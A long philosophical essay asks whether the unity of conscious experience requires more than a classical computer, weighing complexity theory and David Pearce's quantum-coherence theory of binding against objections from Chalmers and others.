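# Does the unity of conscious experience need more than a classical computer?

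## Binding, classical computers and complexity classes

The unity of consciousness is how a person's experiences at one moment belong together. Someone sitting in a garden may see a book, hear birds, feel hungry and think about tomorrow, all of which seem to form a single experience belonging to a single subject. Immanuel Kant wrote about this unity in the eighteenth century. Neuroscientists took it up in the late twentieth as the "binding problem", since the brain handles colour, shape, movement and sound in separate areas. Some philosophers and scientists argue that no ordinary digital computer could have a unified experience, and some of them add that the unity gives minds computing power that such machines lack. Others think the right program would be enough to give a computer unified experience.

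### Feature binding and phenomenal binding

Suppose a person sees a red apple roll past a still green pear. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to colour, others to shape and others to movement, and the brain has to assign the red and the movement to the apple and the green to the pear. *Feature binding* is assigning features to the right objects, whether or not anyone experiences anything. The person also experiences the redness, the roundness and the rolling together. *Phenomenal binding* is the joining of many contents into one experience that one subject has. A fruit-sorting robot with a camera does feature binding, but it is disputed whether it could do phenomenal binding.

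Revonsuo (1999), in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, made nearly the same distinction. His "stimulus-related binding" is any neural processing, conscious or not, that recovers the unity of an object in the outside world, and his "consciousness-related binding" is the construction of a unified percept. He argued that each can occur without the other. In anaesthetised animals, neurons still fire in synchrony in response to a real object, although the animals presumably experience nothing. Dreams, by contrast, are full of unified people and things that correspond to no outside object.

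The dream case shows less than the anaesthesia case. A dreaming brain has no stimulus to recover, but it presumably still tracks which dream figure has which face, which is feature binding in the wider sense used here. So dreams are not evidence of experience without feature binding, though there is decent evidence of feature binding without experience.

Revonsuo and three colleagues also looked for the difference in the brain's electrical activity. Eight people viewed a random-dot autostereogram, an image that looks like noise until the eyes fuse it into a three-dimensional shape, while electrodes on the scalp recorded rhythms near 40 cycles per second. Several theorists had proposed that such rhythms bind features together. The researchers found no significant difference in the rhythm between steadily seeing the shape and steadily seeing only dots, but it did rise between 500 and 300 milliseconds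 before people pressed a button to report that the shape had appeared. The rhythm therefore seems to accompany forming a percept, and something else must accompany having one. The null result is weak because there were only eight viewers, but it is a useful warning against treating a mechanism of feature binding as an explanation of phenomenal binding.

The philosophers Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, call the first problem a sort of engineering problem. The task is to explain how separate pieces of information jointly guide speech and action, so that a person reports a red square and a blue circle without swapping the colours. Someone could solve that completely and still not know why the joined information comes with any experience. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, ask why, even if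 brain activity comes with experience, it comes with one complex experience rather than a great many tiny ones, perhaps one per neuron. The tiny experiences could conceivably accompany exactly the same information processing.

### One object, one field, one boundary

Binding also varies in scope. *Local binding* joins the features of one object, such as the apple's colour, shape and motion. *Global binding* joins everything a person experiences at one moment into a single field, including the pear, the hum of a fridge and a mild headache.

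Local binding can fail for one feature while still working for others. Revonsuo describes patients with cerebral achromatopsia, who lose colour from their visual world, and patients with akinetopsia, who would see a rolling apple as a series of still pictures. People with Bálint's syndrome can recognise an object but cannot point to it or say where it is. Healthy people also make binding errors. In a 1982 experiment by Treisman and Schmidt, viewers who had too little time to attend to each item reported combinations of colour and form that were not in the display. Revonsuo concludes that the brain uses many binding mechanisms that work partly independently, which is a reason to be wary of assigning "binding" a single computational complexity.

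Global binding is harder to define. Bayne and Chalmers call two experiences phenomenally unified if there is something it is like to have both together, and this includes what it is like to have each. They distinguish this from joint access, which means that a person can report and reason about both contents at once. They read a 1960 experiment by George Sperling as a case of phenomenal unity without joint access. Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a quarter of a second, and a tone then signalled which row to report. Viewers got an average of 3.3 letters right from the signalled row, but only 4.5 of the twelve when asked for the whole display. They could access any one row but not all three together, yet they plausibly had one experience of seeing the whole display. Bayne and Chalmers allow other readings of the result, but if theirs is right, a measure of how widely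 a brain shares information does not measure how unified its experience is.

Not everyone accepts that conscious experience is unified. Revonsuo and Newman (1999), in *Binding and Consciousness*, report that Daniel Dennett regards the unity as an illusion and that Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels think each visual processing system has its own "microconsciousness", with no need for anything to tie these together. Revonsuo and Newman reply that the illusion would still need explaining. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson argue more convincingly that the problem arises even for people who don't believe in one seamless field, because anyone who has ever experienced two words on a page at the same time has had a bound experience that needs explaining.

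The *boundary problem* is the question of what limits binding, so that one experience contains some contents and excludes others. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, credit the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed statement of it, in 1998. They also note that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wondered in 1951 why unified consciousness appears at the level of the body and not of the cell or the state. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), where Gómez-Emilsson works, explains the problem simply in its wiki article *Binding Problem*. If neurons form one mind because they communicate, then families and companies should form minds too, since people also communicate. Some brain areas also communicate more closely within themselves than the brain does as a whole, so one might expect several minds in one brain.

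A proposal that binds any two causally linked items faces this problem, because causal chains extend beyond the skull. Feature binding has no comparable difficulty. An engineer can draw the boundary of a fruit-sorting system wherever it is convenient without changing which crates the apples go into.

### What a classical computer can do

In the 1930s, Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a *Turing machine*. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table specifies what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state the machine enters next. A problem is *computable* if some Turing machine gives the right answer to every instance of it, given unlimited time and tape.

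Some problems are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If a machine H could always decide this, one could build a machine D that takes a program's text as input and uses H to determine whether that program stops when run on its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. When run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

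A problem counts as computable even if solving it would take impractically long. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) describes Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter about deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer can always decide this by trying every string up to that length. But if *n* is 1,000, there are roughly 2^1000 strings, and the universe would run down long before the computer finished.

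Complexity theory studies how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size *n* of the input. Theorists call an algorithm *efficient* if the number stays below some polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^*n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps. Factoring an *n*-digit number into primes takes about 2^(*n*^(1/3)) steps by the fastest classical method that Aaronson reports, which counts as inefficient. He concedes that an algorithm needing *n*^10000 steps would count as efficient yet be useless in practice. But such cases are rare, and the classification stays the same under almost any change in the machine's design.

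A *classical computer* is a machine whose states and steps a Turing machine can simulate with at most polynomial slowdown, and which does not use quantum superposition as a resource. Phones, data centres and the neural networks that run on them all qualify. Transistors depend on quantum physics, but the computation they carry out in these machines does not use superposition.

### Five complexity classes

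A *complexity class* is a set of problems that can be solved within a stated limit on time, memory or another resource. Five such classes matter for the arguments about binding.

| Class | What it holds | An everyday member |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a classical computer solves in polynomial time | Finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map |
| BPP | The same, with random choices and a small chance of error | Checking whether two long algebraic formulas always agree |
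| NP | Problems whose solutions a classical computer can check in polynomial time | Choosing conference guests who will all get along |
| BQP | Problems that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time with a small chance of error | Factoring the large numbers that protect web traffic |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time | Working out whether a player can force a win at Reversi, on a board of any size |

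Strictly, the classes contain only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a route shorter than 100 kilometres exists. A "small chance of error" means at most one in three on any input, and repeating the run and taking the majority answer quickly makes the error negligible. An algorithm for the BPP example puts random numbers into both formulas and compares the results, because formulas that are not equivalent nearly always give different values.

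*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) introduces NP with an organiser who has to house 400 philosophers at a conference. Suppose that only 100 beds are free and that the organiser has a list of pairs who must not both come. Anyone can check a proposed guest list against the forbidden pairs in an afternoon. Finding a list that works is harder, because there are about 10^96 ways to pick 100 people out of 400. The general version of this problem is also *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for all of them.

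Several inclusions are proven. P lies inside BPP because a probabilistic machine can ignore its random bits. BPP lies inside BQP because a quantum computer can run classical steps and get random bits by measurement. BQP lies inside PSPACE for reasons given in the next part. P also lies inside NP. NP lies inside PSPACE because a machine can try every candidate solution in turn, reusing the same memory for each.

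Much less is certain about where the classes differ. Nobody knows whether BQP contains NP, or whether NP contains BQP. A quantum computer can't simply try every guest list at once and pick out the right one, as is popularly believed. A measurement returns only one list, which is almost always useless unless the algorithm has first raised the odds of a good one. The best general method for raising those odds still takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible lists, which grows exponentially with the number of guests.

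Aaronson and Chen (2016), in *Complexity-Theoretic Foundations of Quantum Supremacy Experiments*, pointed out that theorists had no proof even that P differs from PSPACE, and the question remains open. Since BPP and BQP both sit between P and PSPACE, a proof that quantum computers can efficiently solve decision problems that classical ones cannot would also prove that P and PSPACE differ. Anyone who thinks that quantum binding makes minds faster is therefore relying on a quantum speed advantage that is still a conjecture, though a good one, since no one has found an efficient classical algorithm for factoring despite long effort.

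### What it costs to follow a quantum computer

A qubit is a system with two basic states, 0 and 1, that can also be in a superposition of both. Each basic state has an *amplitude*, a number that may be negative or complex. Squaring the amplitude's size gives the probability of finding the qubit in that state when it is measured.

Even a single qubit can behave differently from a classical random bit. The Hadamard gate turns 0 into a superposition in which 0 and 1 each have amplitude 1/√2. It turns 1 into the same superposition except that the amplitude of 1 is −1/√2. Applying the gate twice to a qubit that starts at 0 always gives 0, whereas flipping a coin twice leaves it as random as flipping it once. The path 0→0→1 has amplitude 1/2 and the path 0→1→1 has amplitude −1/2, so the two paths to a final 1 cancel. The two paths to a final 0 each have amplitude 1/2 and add up to 1. The cancellation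 depends on *coherence*, a fixed phase relation between the parts of the superposition. The surroundings tend to destroy that relation, which is called *decoherence*. How fast this happens in a brain is a separate empirical question.

A classical computer can do all of this arithmetic, most directly by storing every amplitude and updating the whole list at each gate. With *n* qubits the list has 2^*n* entries, and *Refined Criteria for QRAM Error Suppression via Efficient Large-Scale QRAM Simulator* (2025) gives the running time for *m* gates as proportional to *m* × 2^*n*. For 50 qubits, the list has about 10^15 amplitudes and takes up roughly 18 petabytes at the usual 16 bytes each. *Full-State Quantum Circuit Simulation by Using Data Compression* (2019) mentions a simulation of 45 qubits that took 0.5 petabytes on a supercomputer. Each further qubit doubles the memory needed, which is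 why, according to *Recursive Path-Summing Simulation of Quantum Computation* (2017), many researchers at the time took 50 qubits as the classical limit.

The machine can get around the memory limit by adding up paths one at a time, as in the Hadamard example, and erasing each before it starts the next, instead of storing amplitudes. Each path needs memory only in proportion to the number of gates. But this takes a long time, because a circuit with *n* qubits and *d* layers of gates may have about 2^(*dn*) paths, which is 2^1000 for 50 qubits and 20 layers. Aaronson and Chen found a faster method by adapting an idea of Walter Savitch's. They cut the circuit in half, sum over every possible state at the midpoint, and treat each half in the same way. This still needs only polynomial memory, and the time falls to *d*^O(*n*), which for the same circuit is on the order of 10^65 steps instead of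 10^301. That is still far too slow to use in practice, but it shows that polynomial memory is enough, and so that BQP lies inside PSPACE.

Not every quantum process takes this much computation to simulate. *Refined Criteria for QRAM Error Suppression* cites a simulator that handled 102 qubits in under four minutes with 100 megabytes of memory, because most of the amplitudes stayed at zero. Classical computers can also efficiently simulate circuits of any size built only from Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard gate and can produce plenty of entanglement. Finding superposition in neurons would therefore not, by itself, show that they compute anything that is hard for a classical computer.

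A Turing machine could therefore do everything that a mind built on quantum computation could do, to any desired precision, though perhaps absurdly slowly. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his notes for a 2016 debate with the physicist Roger Penrose, Aaronson defends the same conclusion for the known laws of physics in general. Penrose thinks that the mind does go beyond the computable, and Aaronson credits him with understanding that known physics doesn't allow this, so the brain would need some new physical ingredient. Those who accept quantum mechanics as it stands can claim only that a quantum mind would be more efficient than a classical computer.

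### Power and realisation

The debate includes two claims that writers often conflate. The *claim about power* is that bound experience lets a system compute what classical machines cannot compute, or cannot compute efficiently. The *claim about realisation* is that classical machines cannot have bound experience, whatever functions they compute.

Suppose a person and a robot sort apples at a conveyor belt. They put the same apples in the same crates, and as the loads grow, their sorting times increase at the same rate. If the person experiences a single scene while the robot, like any classical machine, has no experience, then the claim about realisation is true. The claim about power is still false if a classical machine can match human beings in everything they do, both in the results and in how the time taken grows with the size of the task.

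Suppose instead that brains bind experience through a quantum computation that also lets them factor huge numbers efficiently, and that no classical computer can factor them efficiently. Suppose also that functionalism is true, the view that a mental state is determined by its causal role, whatever the system is made of. A classical computer that fully simulated such a brain would then have the same bound experience, spread over an enormously long time. In this case, the claim about power would be true of brains, but the claim about realisation would be false.

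The second case works only because just some bound systems have the power. If every bound system could outperform every classical machine, a bound classical machine would have to outperform itself. That is impossible, so no classical machine could be bound, and the claim about realisation would follow. An argument from power to realisation therefore needs the premise that every bound system can outperform every classical machine, and that premise has to be argued for.

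Even if binding is useful, it may not give the mind more computational power than a classical computer. Qualia Computing's *types of binding* (2020) reproduces a hypothesis that binding gives the mind something like a scale model in a wind tunnel, where changing the wing alters the airflow around the whole plane. This may be a good account of what unified experience is for, but engineers also simulate airflow on classical computers, so the comparison gives no reason to think that such machines could not do the same work. Even if binding did add computational power, that power would not explain experience. Aaronson remarks that a device able to solve the halting problem seems just as "robotic" as a Turing machine.

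Applying complexity classes to minds can also mislead because the classes sort problems, meaning infinite collections of instances, and not physical objects. Aaronson and Chen make this point about molecules. A single molecule is a single instance, and it may be hard to simulate because the general problem is hard or because nobody has yet found a shortcut for that molecule. So chemists' inability to calculate the behaviour of some molecules exactly does not show, as people sometimes conclude, that such a molecule is already a quantum computer that outperforms classical ones at simulating itself.

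The same goes for a brain that sees a red apple. The scene has one correct description, and a machine that stores this description could print it immediately. Claims that a brain "is in BQP" or that an experience "is NP-hard" have no clear meaning until someone specifies a task that can grow, such as matching *n* colours to *n* shapes, and shows how the time must grow with it. For quantum devices, Aaronson and Chen ask for a speed advantage over the best classical program. Theory must have predicted the advantage, and it must widen as the instances get larger and disappear when the experimenter removes the quantum behaviour. Such evidence would support the claim about power. It could not test the claim about realisation, because membership of a class depends only on questions, answers and the resources spent on them, and the two apple sorters do not differ in any of these.

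## The view that binding needs quantum coherence

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks that the two apple sorters differ in their physics, even though they fill the crates identically. In his view, the parts of the person's brain that detect red, roundness and movement briefly share one quantum state, and that state is the experience of a red apple rolling past. He thinks the robot's circuits work only because they don't share such a state, so the robot has no experience of the apple. This is the claim about realisation, and Pearce has at times made the claim about power as well. A similar argument appeared in 2025, but its author expects that classical machines could match human thinking.

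### Pearce's argument

The fullest version comes from Pearce, in *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, a paper that he wrote in 2014 and updated in 2016. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical. Physics describes how things behave and relate to one another, but not what they are in themselves. Pearce supposes that they are experience, mostly in extremely simple forms.
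2. Neurons that have lost coherence with one another are separate physical things, so firing at the same moment cannot join their tiny experiences into one.
3. A coherent superposition is one physical state and not a collection of states.
4. A bound mind is therefore a rapid succession of coherent superpositions of the neurons that detect colour, edges, movement and other features.

Pearce also assumes that people have bound experiences, and that large systems have no properties beyond those that follow from fundamental physics. From these assumptions, he argues by elimination that a shared quantum state joins the contents of an experience, because something physical has to join them, separate neurons can't, and he finds no other candidate in known physics.

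The idea that experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical goes back to Bertrand Russell, among others. It is attractive because it removes the need to explain how matter without experience gives rise to experience. It doesn't imply that everything is a mind, as Vinding and Pearce discuss in their 2021 interview, *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*. On this view, a hydrogen atom, a digital computer and a person in dreamless sleep contain only what the psychologist William James called "mind dust", which no single subject experiences as a whole.

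James also gave the classic argument that separate minds do not combine into a larger one. If twelve men are each given one word of a sentence, he argued, there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence, however tightly the men are packed together. Chalmers quotes the passage at length in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*. In Pearce's version, millions of Americans each feel a pinprick, but no continent-sized agony results, even if they are all in constant contact by radio. Pearce thinks the same is true of neurons, which are separated by gaps of 20 to 40 nanometres at chemical synapses.

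The physicist Max Tegmark denies that binding is a problem. A vibration extends along a whole guitar string, but a change of mathematical variables lets us describe it as a single item. He suggests that thoughts are more complicated patterns of this sort in a network of neurons. In BLTC Research's *All At Sea?*, an appendix to his paper, Pearce replies that if the Americans performed a Mexican wave, someone in an aeroplane would see one wave, but a brain has no such spectator above its neurons. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that describing a pattern as one thing makes it one experience. It doesn't work against someone who thinks that single neurons have no experiences and that experience belongs to the whole pattern from the start. To answer that person, Pearce has to rely on the claim that experience is already present in the smallest physical things.

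### One state or many

The premise that a superposition is one state has a precise meaning in some cases. Suppose one neuron detects red and another detects movement, and that, in a simplified model, each can only fire or rest. In quantum mechanics, the pair has four amplitudes, one for each combination. If each neuron had its own separate state, with amplitudes *a* and *b* for the red detector to fire or rest and *c* and *d* for the movement detector, the joint amplitudes would be the products *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*.

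Suppose that the pair has an amplitude of 1/√2 for both firing, 1/√2 for both resting, and zero for the two mixed cases. Since *ad* is zero, either *a* or *d* must be zero. That makes either *ac* or *bd* zero, but both should be 1/√2. So no pair of separate states can produce this joint state. Physicists call such a pair *entangled*, and entanglement is the best case for saying that two things have become one.

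Superposition without entanglement does not have this effect. If all four combinations have an amplitude of 1/2, the pair is in a superposition, but each neuron still has a state of its own, because setting *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* all to 1/√2 gives those amplitudes. Pearce mostly writes about superposition, but his argument needs entanglement.

It is also unclear why an entangled state would feel like seeing a red apple roll. The person experiences red *and* movement, but the terms in the entangled state above are alternatives in which either both detectors fire or neither does. The state in which both detectors definitely fire has an amplitude of 1 for that combination and 0 for the rest. This state is not entangled, because it splits into a separate state for each detector, and classical neuroscience can describe it adequately.

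Pearce quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who wrote that a superposed state has properties vaguely intermediate between those of its components. But something intermediate between red and movement is not a red thing moving. Pearce could reply that the state should not be analysed in terms of firing and resting, because a quantum state can be broken down in many equally good ways. That reply would weaken the link between the superposition and the detectors for red and movement, and the rest of his theory relies on that link.

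### Why digital computers would not be subjects

A digital computer stores each bit in something like the charge on a tiny capacitor, and the bit must be a definite 0 or 1 whenever a logic gate reads it. Heat, stray fields and neighbouring circuits carry away traces of the bit's value, so it decoheres. The computer needs this decoherence, because a program written for ordinary logic gates would go wrong if the 0 and the 1 could still interfere, as in the example of the two Hadamard gates. Decoherence therefore keeps the bits definite and separate, so if separate things can't combine into one experience, no pattern of bits is an experience.

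In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, slides for a conference in Berkeley, Pearce (2026) draws this conclusion for large language models and even for a digital emulation of a whole brain. He thinks more speed or complexity would not help. In the interview, Vinding and Pearce consider a computer in which every 0 and 1 is a speck of experience. Pearce thinks the specks would stay separate when the computer ran a program, and he calls such a machine a "micro-experiential zombie".

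Pearce's premises don't quite support the conclusion that a computer contains no bound experience. He thinks that quantum mechanics holds everywhere, and he admits in BLTC Research's appendix that this includes the processor of a PC. He also writes there that a coherent superposition of neurons must be an experience, however brief it is and whether or not it does anything. By the same reasoning, brief superpositions of the electrons in a processor must be experiences too. They would have nothing to do with the program, so Pearce can still conclude that nothing in a computer has a bound experience of what the program is about.

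He also does not dispute that neurons behave classically over the milliseconds in which they fire. The difference between a brain and a chip therefore depends on whether the brain's brief superpositions are orderly in a way that the chip's are not.

Pearce thinks that natural selection made them so. He borrows the physicist Wojciech Zurek's "quantum Darwinism", in which some quantum states survive contact with their surroundings better than others and leave more traces there. If useful superpositions in an ancient nervous system resisted decoherence slightly better, and offspring inherited this resistance, selection could strengthen it. Pearce's example is a simple creature that experiences patches of light and dark, and so can tell when a predator's shadow falls on it. But a light sensor wired to a muscle would respond to the shadow without any experience, so the example doesn't explain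 why selection would favour phenomenal binding over feature binding. Pearce also acknowledges that he has no account of the molecular mechanism.

Tegmark's better-known objection is that, by his calculations, neuronal superpositions last far too briefly to take part in thinking. Pearce accepts that this would be decisive against any theory in which quantum processes have to produce experience from matter that has none. On his own theory, a superposition already is an experience, so it doesn't have to produce one. This answers the objection only for people who already accept that experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical. It also leaves ordinary neuroscience to explain slower processes, such as recognising an apple and reaching for it, as Pearce agrees.

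### What has changed since 2010

Pearce (2010), in *Quantum computing*, an abstract for a conference in Tucson, made both the claim about power and the claim about realisation. He predicted that digital computers would never be interestingly conscious and would never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require binding. The second prediction applies to robots, so it can be compared with what robots now do. He described the binding problem as the creation of a unified percept from widely distributed processing, which doesn't distinguish feature binding from phenomenal binding. If the two were the same, a machine that lacked one would also lack the other.

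In the long paper, Pearce separates the two claims a little. He says that his view does not technically conflict with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any effective computation. He still holds that minds can answer questions that a classical machine cannot even pose, but these are now questions about what unfamiliar kinds of experience are like. By 2026 he expects "quasi-superintelligences" that are not minds.

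So the claim about power has shifted from doing things in the world to knowing experience from the inside. The new claim is much harder to refute by building a clever robot. But the answer to "what is this experience like?" is not a string of symbols that someone could check, so no complexity class covers the question, and the claim is no longer about computing power in the usual sense. Pearce still uses the old language in the 2026 slides, which call binding "the computational superpower of animal nervous systems".

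He has also become more doubtful about quantum computers. In 2010 he thought artificial quantum computers might have forms of unified consciousness unknown to any living thing, and in the long paper he listed future ones as possible subjects of experience. In the slides he asks whether they could support minds that feel pleasure and pain, and answers "Maybe. But probably not". His answer is only about such minds, so he may still think a quantum computer could have some sort of bound experience.

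His estimate of how fast the superpositions follow one another rose from "many billions" a second in 2010 to between 10^13 and more than 10^20 a second in the long paper, where he took his timescales from Tegmark. His tone has also changed. In the abstract, he called the unity of perception an "unfakeable signature" of quantum coherence. In the long paper, he also proposed an interferometry test, and in 2026 he told his audience to believe him only if the experiment supports his view.

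### Does a quantum state have the shape of an experience?

Chalmers's main objection to the theory is about structure, and is part of a wider argument against *panpsychism*, the view that fundamental physical things have experiences. He sets out four claims that each look plausible but can't all be true. The first is that the structure of the smallest experiences matches that of the smallest physical things. The second is that small experiences make up large ones, and the third is that small physical structures make up large ones. The fourth is that the structure of a person's experience does not match the structure of the brain. A visual field has colours laid out from left to right and top to bottom, whereas a brain has some 86 billion cells exchanging pulses.

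Pearce's theory seems to avoid the clash, because an entangled system can be large and still count as fundamental, so its experience doesn't have to be built from smaller ones. Chalmers calls this position "quantum holism" and takes it seriously. But he argues that the mismatch returns, because the quantum state of a brain-sized system looks no more like a visual field than the cells do. The joint state of just a hundred two-state detectors has 2^100 amplitudes, or about 10^30, while a scene with a hundred features has about a hundred items, arranged in a space where some are nearer than others.

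In the long paper, Pearce replies that the mismatch may be an artefact of slow instruments. Neuroscientists measure brains over milliseconds and see separate neurons firing together. He expects them to find superpositions of those same neurons at timescales below a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. He adds that experience should be compared with the high-dimensional space in which the quantum state evolves, and that nobody has demonstrated a mismatch between those two.

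Nobody has demonstrated a match there either. Even if Pearce's experiment succeeded completely, it would show which neurons take part in the superposition when someone sees a chair, but not that the state has the structure of seeing a chair. Pearce concedes that there is no "Rosetta Stone" for reading experiences off the equations. His reply shows that the objection isn't fatal, but he still only hopes that the state matches the experience.

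Pearce could accept a looser connection between experience and physical structure, but Chalmers thinks experience would then either do nothing in the physical world or require a drastic revision of physics. Pearce wants to avoid both. Chalmers instead suggests that the structure of a visual field matches the structure of the information that the brain represents. This seems right, but it doesn't support the quantum view, because a classical computer can hold information with the same structure.

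### The argument from two routes

An entry in the Foundational Questions Institute's 2025 essay contest on the question "How Quantum is Life?" reaches much the same conclusion as Pearce without assuming that everything physical is experience (FQxI, 2025). Its author signed it "PearLark" because the rules kept entrants anonymous during the judging. The entry is not among the eight essays that FQxI lists as winning a prize or a special mention.

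PearLark starts from the observation that a reader has several words in mind at once, which it calls "simultaneous phenomenal complexity". It argues that classical physics fails to account for this, whether the physical activity behind it is spread over time or present all at once.

The neural activity behind a unified experience might be spread over time, with neurons firing one after another, perhaps in a loop lasting some milliseconds, so that their contents only seem simultaneous. PearLark objects that in classical physics the present state alone determines what happens next, so activity from a tenth of a second ago cannot combine with what is happening now. If the activity is instead present all at once, it occupies different places in the brain. In classical physics every influence passes from neighbour to neighbour and takes time, so no two neurons can pool their information in an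 instant. Quantum equations also depend only on the present state, so PearLark rejects unity over time there too and looks to quantum physics for something that unites distant places.

The argument about time rules out less than it seems to. An equation of motion determines how one state leads to the next, but neither it nor any other equation in quantum physics determines which stretch of physical activity an experience corresponds to. Identifying an experience with an entangled state therefore adds a principle that links physics to experience, and a defender of the loop can add one too. PearLark replies that the loop has causes, which have causes of their own, so the principle would need careful tuning to keep earlier unconscious processing out of the experience. That is a real difficulty, but it is the boundary problem applied to time, and the entanglement view has a boundary problem too.

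The present state also contains traces of the past. Pearce relies on this when he writes in the 2010 abstract that each ultra-short superposition can encode hundreds of milliseconds of experienced time. Someone who thinks the brain is classical can likewise say that a brief brain state encodes a longer stretch of experienced time, which leaves only the question about distance.

There, PearLark's emphasis on instant interaction is misplaced. Light crosses a brain in about half a nanosecond, and nothing in ordinary experience shows that its contents are simultaneous to within a nanosecond. PearLark replies by asking how much delay a theory could allow without becoming arbitrary, and points out that exact simultaneity is no better. By relativity, events that are simultaneous for a neuron in the middle of a rotating head may not be simultaneous for one at the edge. The order of two measurements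 on distant entangled particles can also depend on the observer's motion, so quantum theories have the same problem.

More importantly, interactions in quantum field theory are also local, and no signal travels faster than light. In classical physics, a complete list of where each part is and what it is doing describes the whole, but a quantum whole may have a state that can't be split into states of its parts, as with the two neurons. PearLark's case is stronger if it relies on this difference, but it must then assume that one experience has to correspond to one physical thing.

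Vinding defends that assumption in his interview with Pearce. He argues that if an experience and its physical basis are the same thing under two descriptions, one experience can't be many physical things. He finds it highly counterintuitive that lighthouses hundreds of kilometres apart could support a single mind by exchanging signals. However, the identity rules out less than he suggests, since one army is the same thing as its thousands of soldiers, suitably organised. Pearce would answer that the unity of an experience, unlike that of an army, doesn't depend on how people describe it.

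Chalmers offers a different answer when he discusses whether introspection reveals the nature of consciousness. Introspection might show what an experience is like without showing what it is made of. Someone could then know for certain that her experience is unified without knowing how many physical things it consists of. Chalmers does find it hard to see how a hundred subjects could add up to another one, because it seems conceivable that the hundred exist without a further subject. But that is a problem for people who think the parts already have experiences.

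So the two-route argument has force for people who identify experience with fundamental physical things and allow no new laws for large systems. PearLark accepts that dualism and strong emergence would avoid the argument, but treats them as fallbacks because they need either testable new physics or experience that has no effects. Functionalists would also avoid it, because they don't need a system's parts to form one fundamental thing.

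### Entanglement, collapse, purity and the vacuum

People who agree that something quantum unites experience disagree about what it is. PearLark describes several proposals, and Atai Barkai's is the closest of them to Pearce's. Barkai matches entangled states to "qualia clusters", and the entanglement itself makes everything in one cluster belong together in experience. He then has to say which of the many clusters in a brain is the person.

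Michael Wiest (2025) appeals instead to the *collapse* of a quantum state, the sudden change in which one definite outcome replaces a superposition. Collapse acts on the whole entangled state at once, so widely separated parts jointly determine the outcome. Wiest also argues that this gives organisms an evolutionary advantage that no classical model could provide. He works within a theory by Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, which places the relevant states in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem is a separate reason for holding that theory.

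Wiest and Pearce both propose "quantum mind" theories, but the two theories can't both be right. Pearce holds that collapse never happens, and that his theory is false if superposition breaks down in the brain. He expects an interference experiment on neurons to succeed in a case where, he says, Penrose and Hameroff would expect it to fail.

The physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and the microprocessor designer Federico Faggin associate an experience with a *pure* quantum state, the most complete description of a system that quantum mechanics allows. In the example of the entangled neurons, the pair is in a pure state, but the red detector alone is not, since all one can say about it is that it has an even chance of being found firing. Purity therefore has an advantage over entanglement as a criterion for where an experience ends, because it picks out the pair and excludes its members. However,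 a warm, wet system almost never stays in a pure state, which is a difficulty for this view.

Joachim Keppler looks for the source of unity outside the neurons. In quantum field theory, even empty space has a state, and that state is entangled across all distances, though the correlations weaken quickly as the distance grows. Keppler proposes that small columns of cortical cells couple to this background in the electromagnetic field. The brain would then draw on a unity that already exists instead of creating one, and the hard part would be explaining why each person gets only a small piece of it.

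### Signals, boundaries and subjects

By the *no-communication theorem*, nothing done to one part of an entangled system changes the probabilities of the results at another part. In the two-neuron example, if nobody checks the red detector, the movement detector has a 1/2 probability of being found firing. If someone checks the red detector first, half the time both detectors are found firing, and half the time both are found resting, so the movement detector's overall probability is still 1/2. Entanglement therefore cannot carry a signal from the red detector to the movement detector, and it is hard to see how it could let them combine their contents.

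FQxI's essayist replies that the parts may still influence each other at the moment of measurement, even if no outside observer could use the influence to send a message. Whether such an influence exists depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Pearce replies more simply that the parts of a superposition don't need to exchange anything, because they interfere without interacting and the whole is already one state. This answers the objection, but PearLark can't easily use it, because it rejects synchronised firing partly for not providing instant sharing of information. If sharing isn't necessary, classical theories would fail only because their wholes split into parts.

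Entanglement also extends too far to mark the edge of a mind. Suppose a passing ion goes left if both neurons fire and right if both rest. The three now have an amplitude of 1/√2 for "both fire, ion left" and 1/√2 for "both rest, ion right". The pair on its own no longer shows any interference, so it has decohered. Decoherence of this kind is the spread of entanglement into the surroundings, and here the entangled state has grown to include the ion.

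Pearce calls decoherence "phenomenal unbinding" and writes that the wavefunction of the universe is not a mind. But he also holds that there is only one wavefunction and that its branches never separate completely. If being part of one inseparable state is enough for binding, the ion should enlarge the mind. His best reply is to add a requirement that a system counts as one subject only while its own parts can still interfere with each other. The pair then stops being a subject when the ion passes. However, interference fades gradually, and Pearce needs a fact about where one mind stops. PearLark suggests looking for a natural boundary in the topology of entanglement, or in which connections matter to a particular organism, but offers both only as ideas for research.

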